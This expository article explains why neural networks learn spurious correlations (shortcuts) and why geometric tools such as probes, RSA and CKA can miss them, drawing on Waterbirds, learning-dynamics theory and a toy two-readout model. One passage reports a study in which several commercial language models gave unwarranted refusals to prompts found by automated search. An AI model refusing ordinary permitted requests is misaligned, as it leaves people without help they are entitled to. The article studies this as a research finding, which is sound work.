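# Spurious correlations that the geometry of a neural network's representations does not reveal

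## Shortcuts, representations and the question to be settled

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct label that holds in the training data but is not part of the intended task and may not hold in other data. Neural networks learn such links easily because training adjusts their weights until their outputs match the labels. If a feature accompanies the right answer in every training example, a network can use it to match the labels as well as it could with the core feature, the one that defines the right answer. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that uses a spurious correlation.

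The stock example is a set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut photographed birds out of their backgrounds and pasted them onto new ones, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to sort the birds into waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and landbirds. In the training set of this collection, Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. A gull over the ocean is an aligned example, because a shortcut through the background gives the right answer. A gull in a bamboo forest is a conflicting example, because the same shortcut gives the wrong one. (Many papers, *Just Train Twice* (2021) among them, speak of "majority" and "minority" groups instead.)

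*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, and wrong on all 240 in which the bird and background conflict.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on these pictures in the ordinary way. It labelled every training image correctly, including the conflicting ones. On new pictures, weighted to the same mix as the training set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 60.0%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was less than four points lower, at 93.8%,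 while worst-group accuracy was more than fifty points lower, at 6.7%. The degree to which a network relies on a shortcut can therefore vary widely with little change in its average accuracy on data like the training data.

That is a familiar weakness of testing by outputs, and it is one reason for looking inside the network instead.

### What geometric analysis measures

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A picture's representation at a given layer is that list treated as a vector, so each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per unit in the layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the representations of $N$ inputs as a matrix $R$ with one row per input and one column per unit. Representational geometry is the arrangement of those $N$ points: their distances, angles, directions,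 clusters and dimensions.

The notion has a long history in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, likewise describe a brain region as a space with one axis per neuron and one point per perceived object, and hold that the geometry of the points defines the nature of the representation. Much of what follows is about how far this claim holds when the question is what a network's output depends on.

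The simplest measurement is a table of distances between the representations of every pair of inputs. If pictures with water lie close together and far from the rest, they form a cluster, regardless of which birds they show. Principal components are the directions along which the points spread out, ordered from most spread to least, and plotting the points along the first two gives the scatter plots common in papers.

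A concept direction is a direction along which one chosen feature appears to vary. One simple way to find one is to subtract the average representation of the land pictures from the average representation of the water pictures. In a famous example from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Such regularities can hold for only some words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

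Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic method behind a linear probe, which is to train a classifier on labeled examples to predict some property from a model's representations. If a linear classifier succeeds on fresh inputs, the property is encoded in the sense that it can be recovered from the activations. Failure is weaker evidence, since a feature may be encoded in a form that no linear classifier can read. The result also depends heavily on how the investigator defines the property. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore insist that a claim about linear representation is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

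Two further tools compare whole geometries, for instance those of two networks, or of a network and a brain region. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works in steps. Choose a measure of similarity or distance $s$ and compute the table $S_{ij} = s(R_i, R_j)$ for every pair of inputs. Do the same for the second system, with the same inputs, to get $S'$. Then write out the entries below the diagonal of each table as a list, $v(S)$ and $v(S')$, and correlate the lists:

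$$\mathrm{RSA}(R, R') = \mathrm{corr}\big(v(S),\, v(S')\big)$$

With 1,000 pictures, each list has 499,500 distances. Researchers often compare the lists using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain that the method is attractive because nobody has to work out which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does a similar job with dot products. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two sets of representations of the same inputs, with each column shifted to have mean zero. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define the linear version as

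$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of one system and every unit of the other, which comes to the same as measuring the overlap between the two input-by-input similarity tables. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating either cloud of points, reflecting it or enlarging it uniformly leaves the score unchanged. RSA has the same property if $s$ is ordinary Euclidean distance. This is deliberate, because the numbering of units in a network is arbitrary and two training runs will not agree on it.

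These tools find stable structure. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while the best method outside the CKA family reached 45.4%. The large principal components and the distances between examples were also similar across runs. An investigator who reports that a model's geometry is orderly and reproducible may well be right.

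### Encoded, relied upon, harmful

How much the bird classifier relies on the background is measured by how much its output changes when, for example, a forest replaces the ocean and the bird stays the same. A probe provides evidence about whether the background is encoded. The classifier may therefore not use the background even if a probe recovers "water" or "land" almost perfectly from its last layer, and it may use the background even if a probe finds nothing.

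Lee, Canby and colleagues describe the difference in terms of two stages, one from the input to the representation and the other from the representation to the output. A probe provides evidence about the first stage. Evidence about the second requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the representation and observing what the model then does.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) tests both what can be decoded from a model's tokens and which tokens affect its output. The model is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and carries a separate vector, or token, for each patch through its layers, along with one summary token from which it makes its prediction. Huang and Chang trained it to count between one and ten black shapes on a blank grid, which it learned to do without error. They then trained probes to predict the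 count from individual tokens at each layer. Separately, they copied a token's activations from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed.

In the final layers, probes read the count from the tokens of object patches with more than 90% accuracy, yet copying those tokens into the run of another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the same tokens, but copying a token from an image with two objects into the run of an image with one changed the answer from one to two. Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but copying that token was effective only in the last ones. These patterns held over 20 pairs of images. The evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task, and copying a whole token tests whether the model uses that token, not whether it uses the count. Still, it is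 enough to refute any general inference that a model uses information because its representations encode it.

Language models show a milder form of the same gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly recoverable in all four models tested. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, pushing the representation along the recovered directions often only weakly affected the predicted words. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but warn that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires careful thought.

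Whether a model's reliance on a spurious correlation is harmful is a separate question, and measurements on the model alone cannot answer it. The harm depends on how often conflicting cases occur in use and how serious the resulting mistakes are. A bird classifier that relies on the background will do little harm on a lake where almost every bird is a waterbird, but a good deal in a flooded forest, where land birds also appear against water. Reliance can also be objectionable while the correlation holds, as when the law forbids using a protected characteristic in a decision.

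### The claim at issue

The claim that geometry can miss shortcuts comes from a May 2026 position paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, by Lee, Liu and colleagues (Isabelle Lee, not the Sewoong Lee of the survey above). They argue that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, could be a way to evaluate them, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. But they add that even where geometric interpretations are stable, models often learn spurious correlations that "may not be evident through geometric analysis alone".

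That sentence could mean that some shortcuts do not show up in some of the usual geometric summaries, at least for the inputs the investigator used, or, more strongly, that no geometric analysis could reveal them. The paper reports no experiment of its own on this, and its wording commits it only to the weaker reading, which is also more plausible. Klabunde and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion, from the literature on similarity scores, that one cannot in general expect the similarity of two models' representations to track the similarity of their outputs. But the weaker reading leaves nearly all the practical questions open: which shortcuts go undetected, in which summaries and for which inputs.

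An imaginary translation model shows how the trouble can arise. The model turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". English leaves the doctor's gender open, Spanish grammar requires a choice, and the model has produced the masculine. Did it do so because the sentence is about a doctor? Lee and colleagues suppose, for simplicity, training data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. They further suppose that an investigator has found a single neuron whose activation causes the masculine "el". On every sentence that resembles the training data the neuron is active exactly when the person is a doctor, which is also exactly when the person is male. Nothing in those sentences favours one description over the other. They part company only on people whom the data lack:

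| Person in the sentence | Possible in the training data | Neuron, if it stands for "doctor" | Neuron, if it stands for "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | yes | active | active |
| Woman with another job | yes | inactive | inactive |
| Female doctor | no | active | inactive |
| Man with another job | no | inactive | active |

The choice matters, because on the "doctor" reading the model infers gender from profession, while on the "male" reading the neuron merely passes on a gender established elsewhere. (That does not quite clear the model. In the stethoscope sentence nothing establishes the gender, so an earlier layer may have derived "male" from "doctor".)

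The ambiguity in this example remains even though the investigator has causal evidence that the neuron controls the output, so the problem is not particular to geometry. Geometric tools can't resolve it either, because with these data a probe for "doctor" and a probe for "male" train on identical labels, and the two concept directions are the same vector. Resolving it requires inputs on which the two features differ. Lee and colleagues note that both readings can be reproducible and that only their differing predictions outside the training distribution can decide between them. Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the bird and background don't match. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* removes those images in one of its experiments, which leaves the bird classifier with the same ambiguity as the translator.

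The same paper also makes a case for geometry. Even if nobody had ever thought of gender bias in translation, an investigator who examined the model's responses to its training data might find the features for profession and gender entangled, suspect a problem, and test for it by writing sentences about female doctors, without having seen one in the data. There is some precedent in word vectors, where researchers found gender stereotypes along a particular direction in 2016 and then tried to remove them by editing the vectors. But Gonen and Goldberg, whom Lee and colleagues cite in this connection, concluded in 2019 that such editing hides the bias without removing it.

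Lee and colleagues argue that this amounts to prediction only if the investigator commits to a specific geometric quantity. They name three candidates without endorsing any: the angle between the subspaces that two concepts occupy, the intrinsic dimensionality of the representations (roughly, how many independent directions the points fill), and the distance between the distributions of points belonging to two concepts. Each leads to a different prediction about where the model will fail. They also require the quantity to distinguish between explanations, because quite different geometric changes can accompany the same pattern of failures. The claim that "doctor" and "male" are "entangled" is too vague to test, but a claim about the angle between their directions could be tested if somebody stated in advance how small the angle must be and how many sentences about female doctors the model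 would then get wrong.

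## Which correlations a model is likely to pick up

Someone must suspect that profession and gender affect a translation model's output before they would think to test it on sentences about female doctors. A large training set contains many accidental correlations, and a model will use only some of them. We can predict which ones reasonably well from how networks learn.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, lowers a network's average loss over the training examples. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This average treats all predictive features alike. Suppose that in a set of blurry photographs the bird's shape indicates the right label 90% of the time and the background 80% of the time, with independent errors. A classifier that uses only the shape can reach an average loss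 of 0.33. One that uses both can reach 0.25, because it can be more confident when they agree and less confident when they don't. The best classifier therefore uses the background as a shortcut, at least for data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind, in which a spurious correlation can improve performance as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data.

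In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird is visible and determines the label, so a network could reach zero loss without using the background. The classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained still relied on the background. To explain why, we have to look at how training reaches a low loss.

### Easy features come first

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they built artificial data from two hidden numbers, one core and one spurious, whose signs each predict the label with a chosen accuracy. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor and added it to a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction. A larger factor gives the feature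 a bigger share of the input, much as a background takes up more pixels than a bird.

They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance here is how closely the decisions follow the sign of the spurious number, minus how closely they follow the sign of the core number, measured over a grid of 900 test points. Subtracting the optimal value matters because some use of a predictive feature can be justified, as with the blurry photographs.

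When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks leaned towards the more available one. With enough amplification, they leaned towards it even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units. Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for a very wide two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. The feature with the larger product $a\mu$ has more influence in that network, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of each class average from zero, measured in standard deviations. Accuracies of 90% and 85% correspond to $\mu = 1.28$ and $\mu = 1.04$, so the less accurate feature would have more influence if it were amplified over about 24% more than the other. The derivation uses several approximations, and 24% is not a threshold for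 real networks, but it illustrates how a modest difference in amplification could outweigh a difference in accuracy.

The same thing happens with photographs. Hermann and colleagues resampled Waterbirds so that the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, cutting patches out of the background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy again. These edits make the background less prominent without changing its correlation with the label, so they are good evidence that prominence itself matters.

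Part of the reason is speed. The neural tangent kernel is a table $K$ that records, for every pair of training inputs, how far a small training step on one would move the network's output on the other. In very wide networks it hardly changes during training. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use it to split the network's error into independent patterns across the training set, the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $K$. With squared-error loss, the error in each pattern shrinks exponentially:

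$$\langle v_i,\, Y - f_t \rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\, \langle v_i,\, Y \rangle$$

where $Y$ holds the labels, $f_t$ the outputs at time $t$, $\eta$ the learning rate (the size of each training step) and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalue. Training removes the error twice as fast in a pattern with twice the eigenvalue. For linear networks on clustered data, Lim and colleagues prove that the directions of the larger clusters have the larger eigenvalues. Waterbirds images cluster by background, so the background comes first. (Easy features also tend to fill most of a representation's variance, which affects what principal components can show.)

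An early lead could still disappear by the end of training. Lim and colleagues show that in their setting it doesn't. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma_k^2$ its variance. Take two aligned clusters with 45% of the data each and two conflicting clusters with 5% each, all centred at distance 1 from the origin. If every variance is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.048, a ratio of more than six to one. If every variance is 0.001, they are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. The scatter within clusters is what makes the common pattern dominate. This also helps to square the result with that of Hermann and colleagues, who proved linear networks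 free of availability bias but assumed very little scatter.

Lim and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement by scoring a labelling of the data on how well it lines up with the leading eigenvectors of $K$. In Waterbirds and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the labelling that corresponded to the shortcut scored higher than the true one. They had found the shortcut labellings by looking at the network's predictions, so the method only ranks candidate labellings that have already been found. It can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

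### What is left once the aligned examples fit

With cross-entropy loss, each example's pull on the weights depends on how well the network already handles it. Write the label as $y = \pm 1$ and the output as $f(x)$, so that the margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive for a correct answer and grows with confidence. The pull is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

which is 0.5 at the start, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. Once the background gives a network confident answers on the aligned pictures, those pictures hardly affect the weights any more. They are the bulk of the data and they all show birds, but the network has little left to learn from them.

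In gradient starvation, learning one feature keeps a network from fully learning another that is also predictive. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named it in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their example, every member of a class has one feature and only some have a second. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but the trained network isn't confident about an input that has only the second. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proves, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the dominant feature lowers the network's final response to the other.

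Their illustration uses two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. When they are shifted slightly so that a vertical line can just separate them, the network learns to use only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, another optimiser and another architecture all failed to change this. Using a standard training recipe is therefore not evidence that a model has avoided a shortcut.

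The effect is also spread across a network's layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, layer by layer. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, while deep layers contributed mostly by losing the core feature.

Gradient starvation explains why the aligned examples stop helping the network learn the core feature, but not what happens to the conflicting examples. These have negative margins under the shortcut, so they produce large gradients. The network can fit them by learning the core feature or by keeping the shortcut and fitting each exception separately.

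### Two skews and the margin argument

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why a network would fit exceptions to a spurious correlation when the core feature would cover every example. They used deliberately easy tasks in which the core feature determines the label and a linear classifier can read it. The spurious feature, such as the background, takes two values and only partly predicts the label. In the simplest case, the data occupy four points, one for each combination of label and background.

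On separable data, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy drifts towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. On the four points, this solution gives the background no weight, however strong the correlation, as long as some examples conflict with it. Nagarajan and colleagues found two ways in which actual training departs from this ideal case.

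They call one of them geometric skew. In real data the core feature varies from example to example, and separating more examples takes larger weights. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights that separate the whole training set using the core feature only, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that separate just the conflicting examples. Since the conflicting examples are few, $w_{\text{min}}$ is much smaller. It is then cheaper, in total weight, to handle the aligned examples through the background and keep the core feature for the exceptions. With $r = \lVert w_{\text{min}} \rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ and a spurious feature of size 1, the weight on the spurious feature obeys

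$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, and flipping the background moves an example's margin by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

The other is statistical skew, which appears even on the four points. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps follow the average correlation. If 95% of examples are aligned, the net gradient on the spurious weight is 0.9 times what it would be under a perfect correlation. Later steps undo this, but very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The ratio of the spurious part of the output to the core part declines only as $1/\ln t$, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

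To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced training set and copied its aligned images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. The copies added no new points, so the geometry of the data stayed the same, but networks trained on the larger set relied more on the spurious feature.

They also tinted most pictures in a cats-and-dogs dataset bluish and a few greenish, with no link between tint and animal. When they tested on greenish pictures only, accuracy fell by at least 20%. They trace the drop to a correlation between the label and a particular component of the difference between two colour channels, which an auditor could easily overlook because nobody would see it by looking at the pictures.

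Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend the margin argument in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*. Each of their inputs contains the label itself as the core feature, a spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and 298 coordinates of random noise. To reach a margin of 1, a classifier needs a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the spurious one. The spurious feature conflicts with the label in about 100 of the 1,000 examples. In a space with many dimensions, each example's noise is nearly unique to it, so the classifier can use the noise to pick out the conflicting examples without changing its output much on the rest.

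The trained linear model did this. It classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. On new data it scored about 90% on aligned examples and about 30% on conflicting ones, well below chance. It had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so excess capacity does not explain the failure. Puli and colleagues prove that in this setting the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the conflicting group is small enough and the shortcut feature is large enough. In an audit, perfect accuracy on the conflicting training examples is therefore very weak evidence that a model avoids the shortcut, since it may have memorised those examples.

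Puli and colleagues propose penalising overconfident answers so that all examples have similar margins. A linear classifier with exactly equal margins on their task must use the core feature alone, and the penalties reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language benchmarks. However, Lim and colleagues prove that as one such penalty becomes very strong, the classifier approaches the solution for squared-error loss, which still uses the shortcut. The results differ because the core feature is exact in Puli's task, whereas every direction in Lim's has some scatter, so no linear rule can give every example the same margin.

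### Training followed from start to finish

Most of this theory concerns linear models or networks so wide that they behave like linear ones. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) instead analyze a nonlinear network throughout training.

Each input is a list of $d$ entries, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1 x_2$, which is $+1$ if the first two entries differ and $-1$ if they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither entry alone carries any information about it. The third entry, $x_3$, conflicts with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples and equals it in the rest. The remaining entries are random. The network must combine two entries to find the core feature but needs only $x_3$ for the shortcut. It has two layers of weights with ReLU units between them, and learns by stochastic gradient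 descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each batch of examples. Every batch is freshly drawn, so the network cannot memorise exceptions as Puli's model did.

A neuron here has a vector of input weights and one output weight, and it supports the shortcut if its weight on $x_3$ and its output weight have the same sign. Many neurons fail this condition at first, but a very short opening phase brings the signs into line. In the second phase, the spurious component of each neuron grows exponentially. The core component can grow at a similar rate, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is ten for inputs with 100 entries. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is $x_3$ on almost every input.

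The third phase takes up most of the training. Margins are now large and positive on aligned examples and about equally large and negative on conflicting ones. If $\bar\gamma$ is their typical size and $\psi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the spurious weight changes at each step by roughly

$$\eta\, w_{\text{sp}} \big(1 - \lambda - \psi(\bar\gamma)\big)$$

As $\bar\gamma$ rises, $\psi(\bar\gamma)$ approaches 1 and growth slows. The growth of the core component also shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, apart from a small remainder. Until this point the core feature had only lagged behind the shortcut, but now the shortcut also slows its growth.

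The main theorem says that, with high probability, at the end of training

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{aligned}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}} \le d^{-C}$$

for some large constant $C$. In high dimensions the network is right on practically all aligned inputs and wrong on practically all conflicting ones. By then it has seen about as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut. The theorem applies to extreme correlations, since $\lambda$ must shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer.

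If the share of conflicting examples stays constant, the outcome changes. The expression for the spurious weight reaches zero when $\bar\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is 2.2 for 10% conflicting examples. Training overshoots this point, the spurious weight starts to shrink and the core feature gets its chance. In simulations with 100 entries and a large enough $\lambda$, several neurons picked up the XOR pattern at around step 500. For one idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which the core component overtakes the spurious one. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a core component that starts at 0.001 (a value chosen here for illustration), their formula gives:

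| Share of conflicting examples | Steps until the core component overtakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 370 |
| 5% | about 530 |
| 1% | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | about 11,400 |

The absolute numbers mean little for a real network, but the trend is useful. When exceptions to the spurious correlation are rarer, a network can take many times longer to learn the core feature, and training may stop before it does.

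The network retains the shortcut even when the core feature dominates. In the simulations, its neurons split into separate groups, some for XOR and others for $x_3$, and the second group never fully disappeared. This part of the evidence is preliminary, but it agrees with earlier experiments that LaBonte and Muthukumar cite, and it would explain why retraining only the readout can help. This matters to auditors because a model that handles conflicting examples well may still encode a spurious feature.

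### What weakens the effect

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, affects how much a network relies on spurious correlations. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (ICCV 2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks at many learning rates on artificial, semi-artificial and natural image data. In one dataset, each picture shows two digits. The dim one on the left sets the label, and the bright one on the right agrees with it in 97.5% of the training pictures. Across datasets and architectures, larger learning rates gave higher accuracy on test data without the correlation. Large learning rates also did as well as or better than changes to batch size, momentum, weight penalties or loss function at combining this robustness with use of the core feature and ease of compression.

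Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large steps weaken shortcuts by quickly increasing the size of a network's outputs, which makes its mistakes more confident. Suppose a network relies on a shortcut that gives the wrong answer for 5% of the training examples. While its outputs are near zero, those conflicting examples account for 5% of the total loss. When the outputs reach $\pm 2$ they account for 47%, and at $\pm 6$ for 99%. They then dominate the gradient, as if the data contained many more of them, and the resulting large updates disrupt the shortcut. With small steps, the network may have time to memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut. In their experiments, the largest share of the loss that conflicting examples reached during training correlated strongly with accuracy on the unbiased test set.

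When a model is confident, aligned examples have little effect on training and conflicting examples have a larger one. The larger effect depends on having conflicting examples in the training data, which raising the learning rate cannot provide. Barsbey and colleagues also say that they lack a complete account of the mechanism and have not studied several spurious correlations at once. A large learning rate is therefore at most weak evidence that a model does not rely on a spurious correlation.

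Noisier training updates may also help a model avoid shortcuts. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the class. The network learned the colour quickly and the digit later. Smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, reduced the shortcut bias, while random noise in the images increased it. In their theory, training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. The theory assumes, though, that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist. LaBonte and Muthukumar also trained their network with SGD, using large batches, and under an extreme correlation it still ended up with only the shortcut.

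### Scale and variety

Size alone doesn't remove the problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in the leading language models of the time, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the coding examples happen to use formal vocabulary, that vocabulary can become a cue for writing code. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

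An automated search for prompts that trigger behaviour in the wrong context found some for every model tested. Unwarranted refusals occurred on all 75 final prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but on only 1% for the more capable Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of unnecessary code, at 32%, compared with 28% for Haiku 4.5 and 15% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures measure how readily the search finds failures, not how common they are in ordinary use. Most kinds of failure persisted in tens of per cent of rephrased prompts, so they were not flukes of wording. Murray and colleagues traced many of the failures in Tülu 3 to identifiable patterns in its public training data, but the cause in the commercial models is conjecture because their training data are not public.

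More data helps only if it breaks up the correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines robot training sets pooled from many smaller collections. If two collections have no values in common for two features, say the camera angle and the task, knowing one feature reveals the collection and so tells a good deal about the other. The paper measures the resulting correlation as

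$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the diversity (the entropy, in bits) of both features within both collections. With one camera angle and one task per collection, $C = 0$ and the correlation is perfect. With two equally common values of each, $C = 4$ and it drops to 0.5. With four it is still 0.33. Adding more recordings of the same kind changes nothing, while overlap between the collections weakens the correlation.

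*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples of many different spurious correlations. As the training included more kinds of correlation, the models did better on kinds they had not seen but worse on ordinary examples. The paper suggests that they may have learned new shortcuts during fine-tuning.

### Traits of a likely shortcut

None of the following shows that a model uses a correlation, but each is a reason to put it near the top of the list for testing:

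- Conflicting examples are very rare in the training data, or there are few distinct ones. Count them after removing duplicates.
- The feature takes up a large part of the input or stands out in it, like a background, a bright mark or the format of a prompt.
- A very simple model can predict the label from it, while the core feature requires combining several parts of the input.
- The core feature is small or faint, or varies so much between examples that separating the classes by it takes large weights.
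- The feature follows the seams of the dataset, for instance because each source, hospital or annotation team supplied mostly one label.
- A copy of the model saved early in training makes most of its mistakes on the examples in which the feature and the label disagree.

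## Why two decision rules can share one geometry

An auditor who suspects that a bird classifier relies on the background may not be able to tell from the network's activations, for two reasons. The network may encode both the bird and the background, in which case its reliance on the background depends on how the readout uses them. Or the audit data may contain so few images in which the bird and background conflict that encoding only the bird and encoding only the background produce nearly the same activations. A toy model with two features shows both problems, and its numbers can be checked by hand.

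### One representation, two readouts

Let $c$ be the core feature and $s$ the spurious one, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = c$, both classes are equally common, and $s$ agrees with $c$ in 95% of the examples. An encoder, meaning all the layers before the readout, turns each input into the pair $(c, s)$. The representations then sit at the four corners of a square, with 95% of them at the two corners where the signs agree. Two models share this encoder and differ only in the readout:

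$$\hat y_{\text{core}} = \mathrm{sign}(1 \cdot c + 0 \cdot s), \qquad \hat y_{\text{shortcut}} = \mathrm{sign}(0 \cdot c + 1 \cdot s)$$

The core model has 100% accuracy and the shortcut model has 95%. If the correlation disappears, so that $s$ is a coin flip, the core model's accuracy stays at 100% and the shortcut model's falls to 50%. Flipping $s$ while holding $c$ fixed never changes the core model's answer but always changes the shortcut model's.

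No measurement of the representation alone can detect this difference. The distances between examples are the same in both models, so RSA and CKA both give a perfect score of 1. In both, the first principal component runs along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ and accounts for 95% of the variance. Linear probes recover both $c$ and $s$ perfectly from either model. The concept directions, computed as differences between averages, are also the same in both models: $(2, 1.8)$ for the core feature and $(1.8, 2)$ for the spurious one, about six degrees apart. Better audit data would not help, because the models share an encoder and so have the same representation on any data.

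Let $M$ be any measure that compares two models using only their representations, $R$ and $R'$. If $R = R'$, then $M(R, R') = M(R, R)$, so two different models get the same score as a model compared with itself.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved a theorem of this form about a different question, namely whether training a language model on one task will help it with another. Sweeney scores two tasks by how similarly they would change the output layer. The score $A$ is 1 for a task compared with itself and 0 if the changes have nothing in common. For every measure $M$ that uses only representations, there are two tasks $i$ and $j$ with identical representations, $Z_i = Z_j$, such that

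$$M(Z_i, Z_j) = M(Z_i, Z_i) \quad \text{although} \quad A(i, j) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ A(i, i) = 1$$

The proof uses two tasks that share an encoder but no answer labels, so training on one changes output weights that training on the other does not change. Therefore, no formula can recover $A$ from a CKA score.

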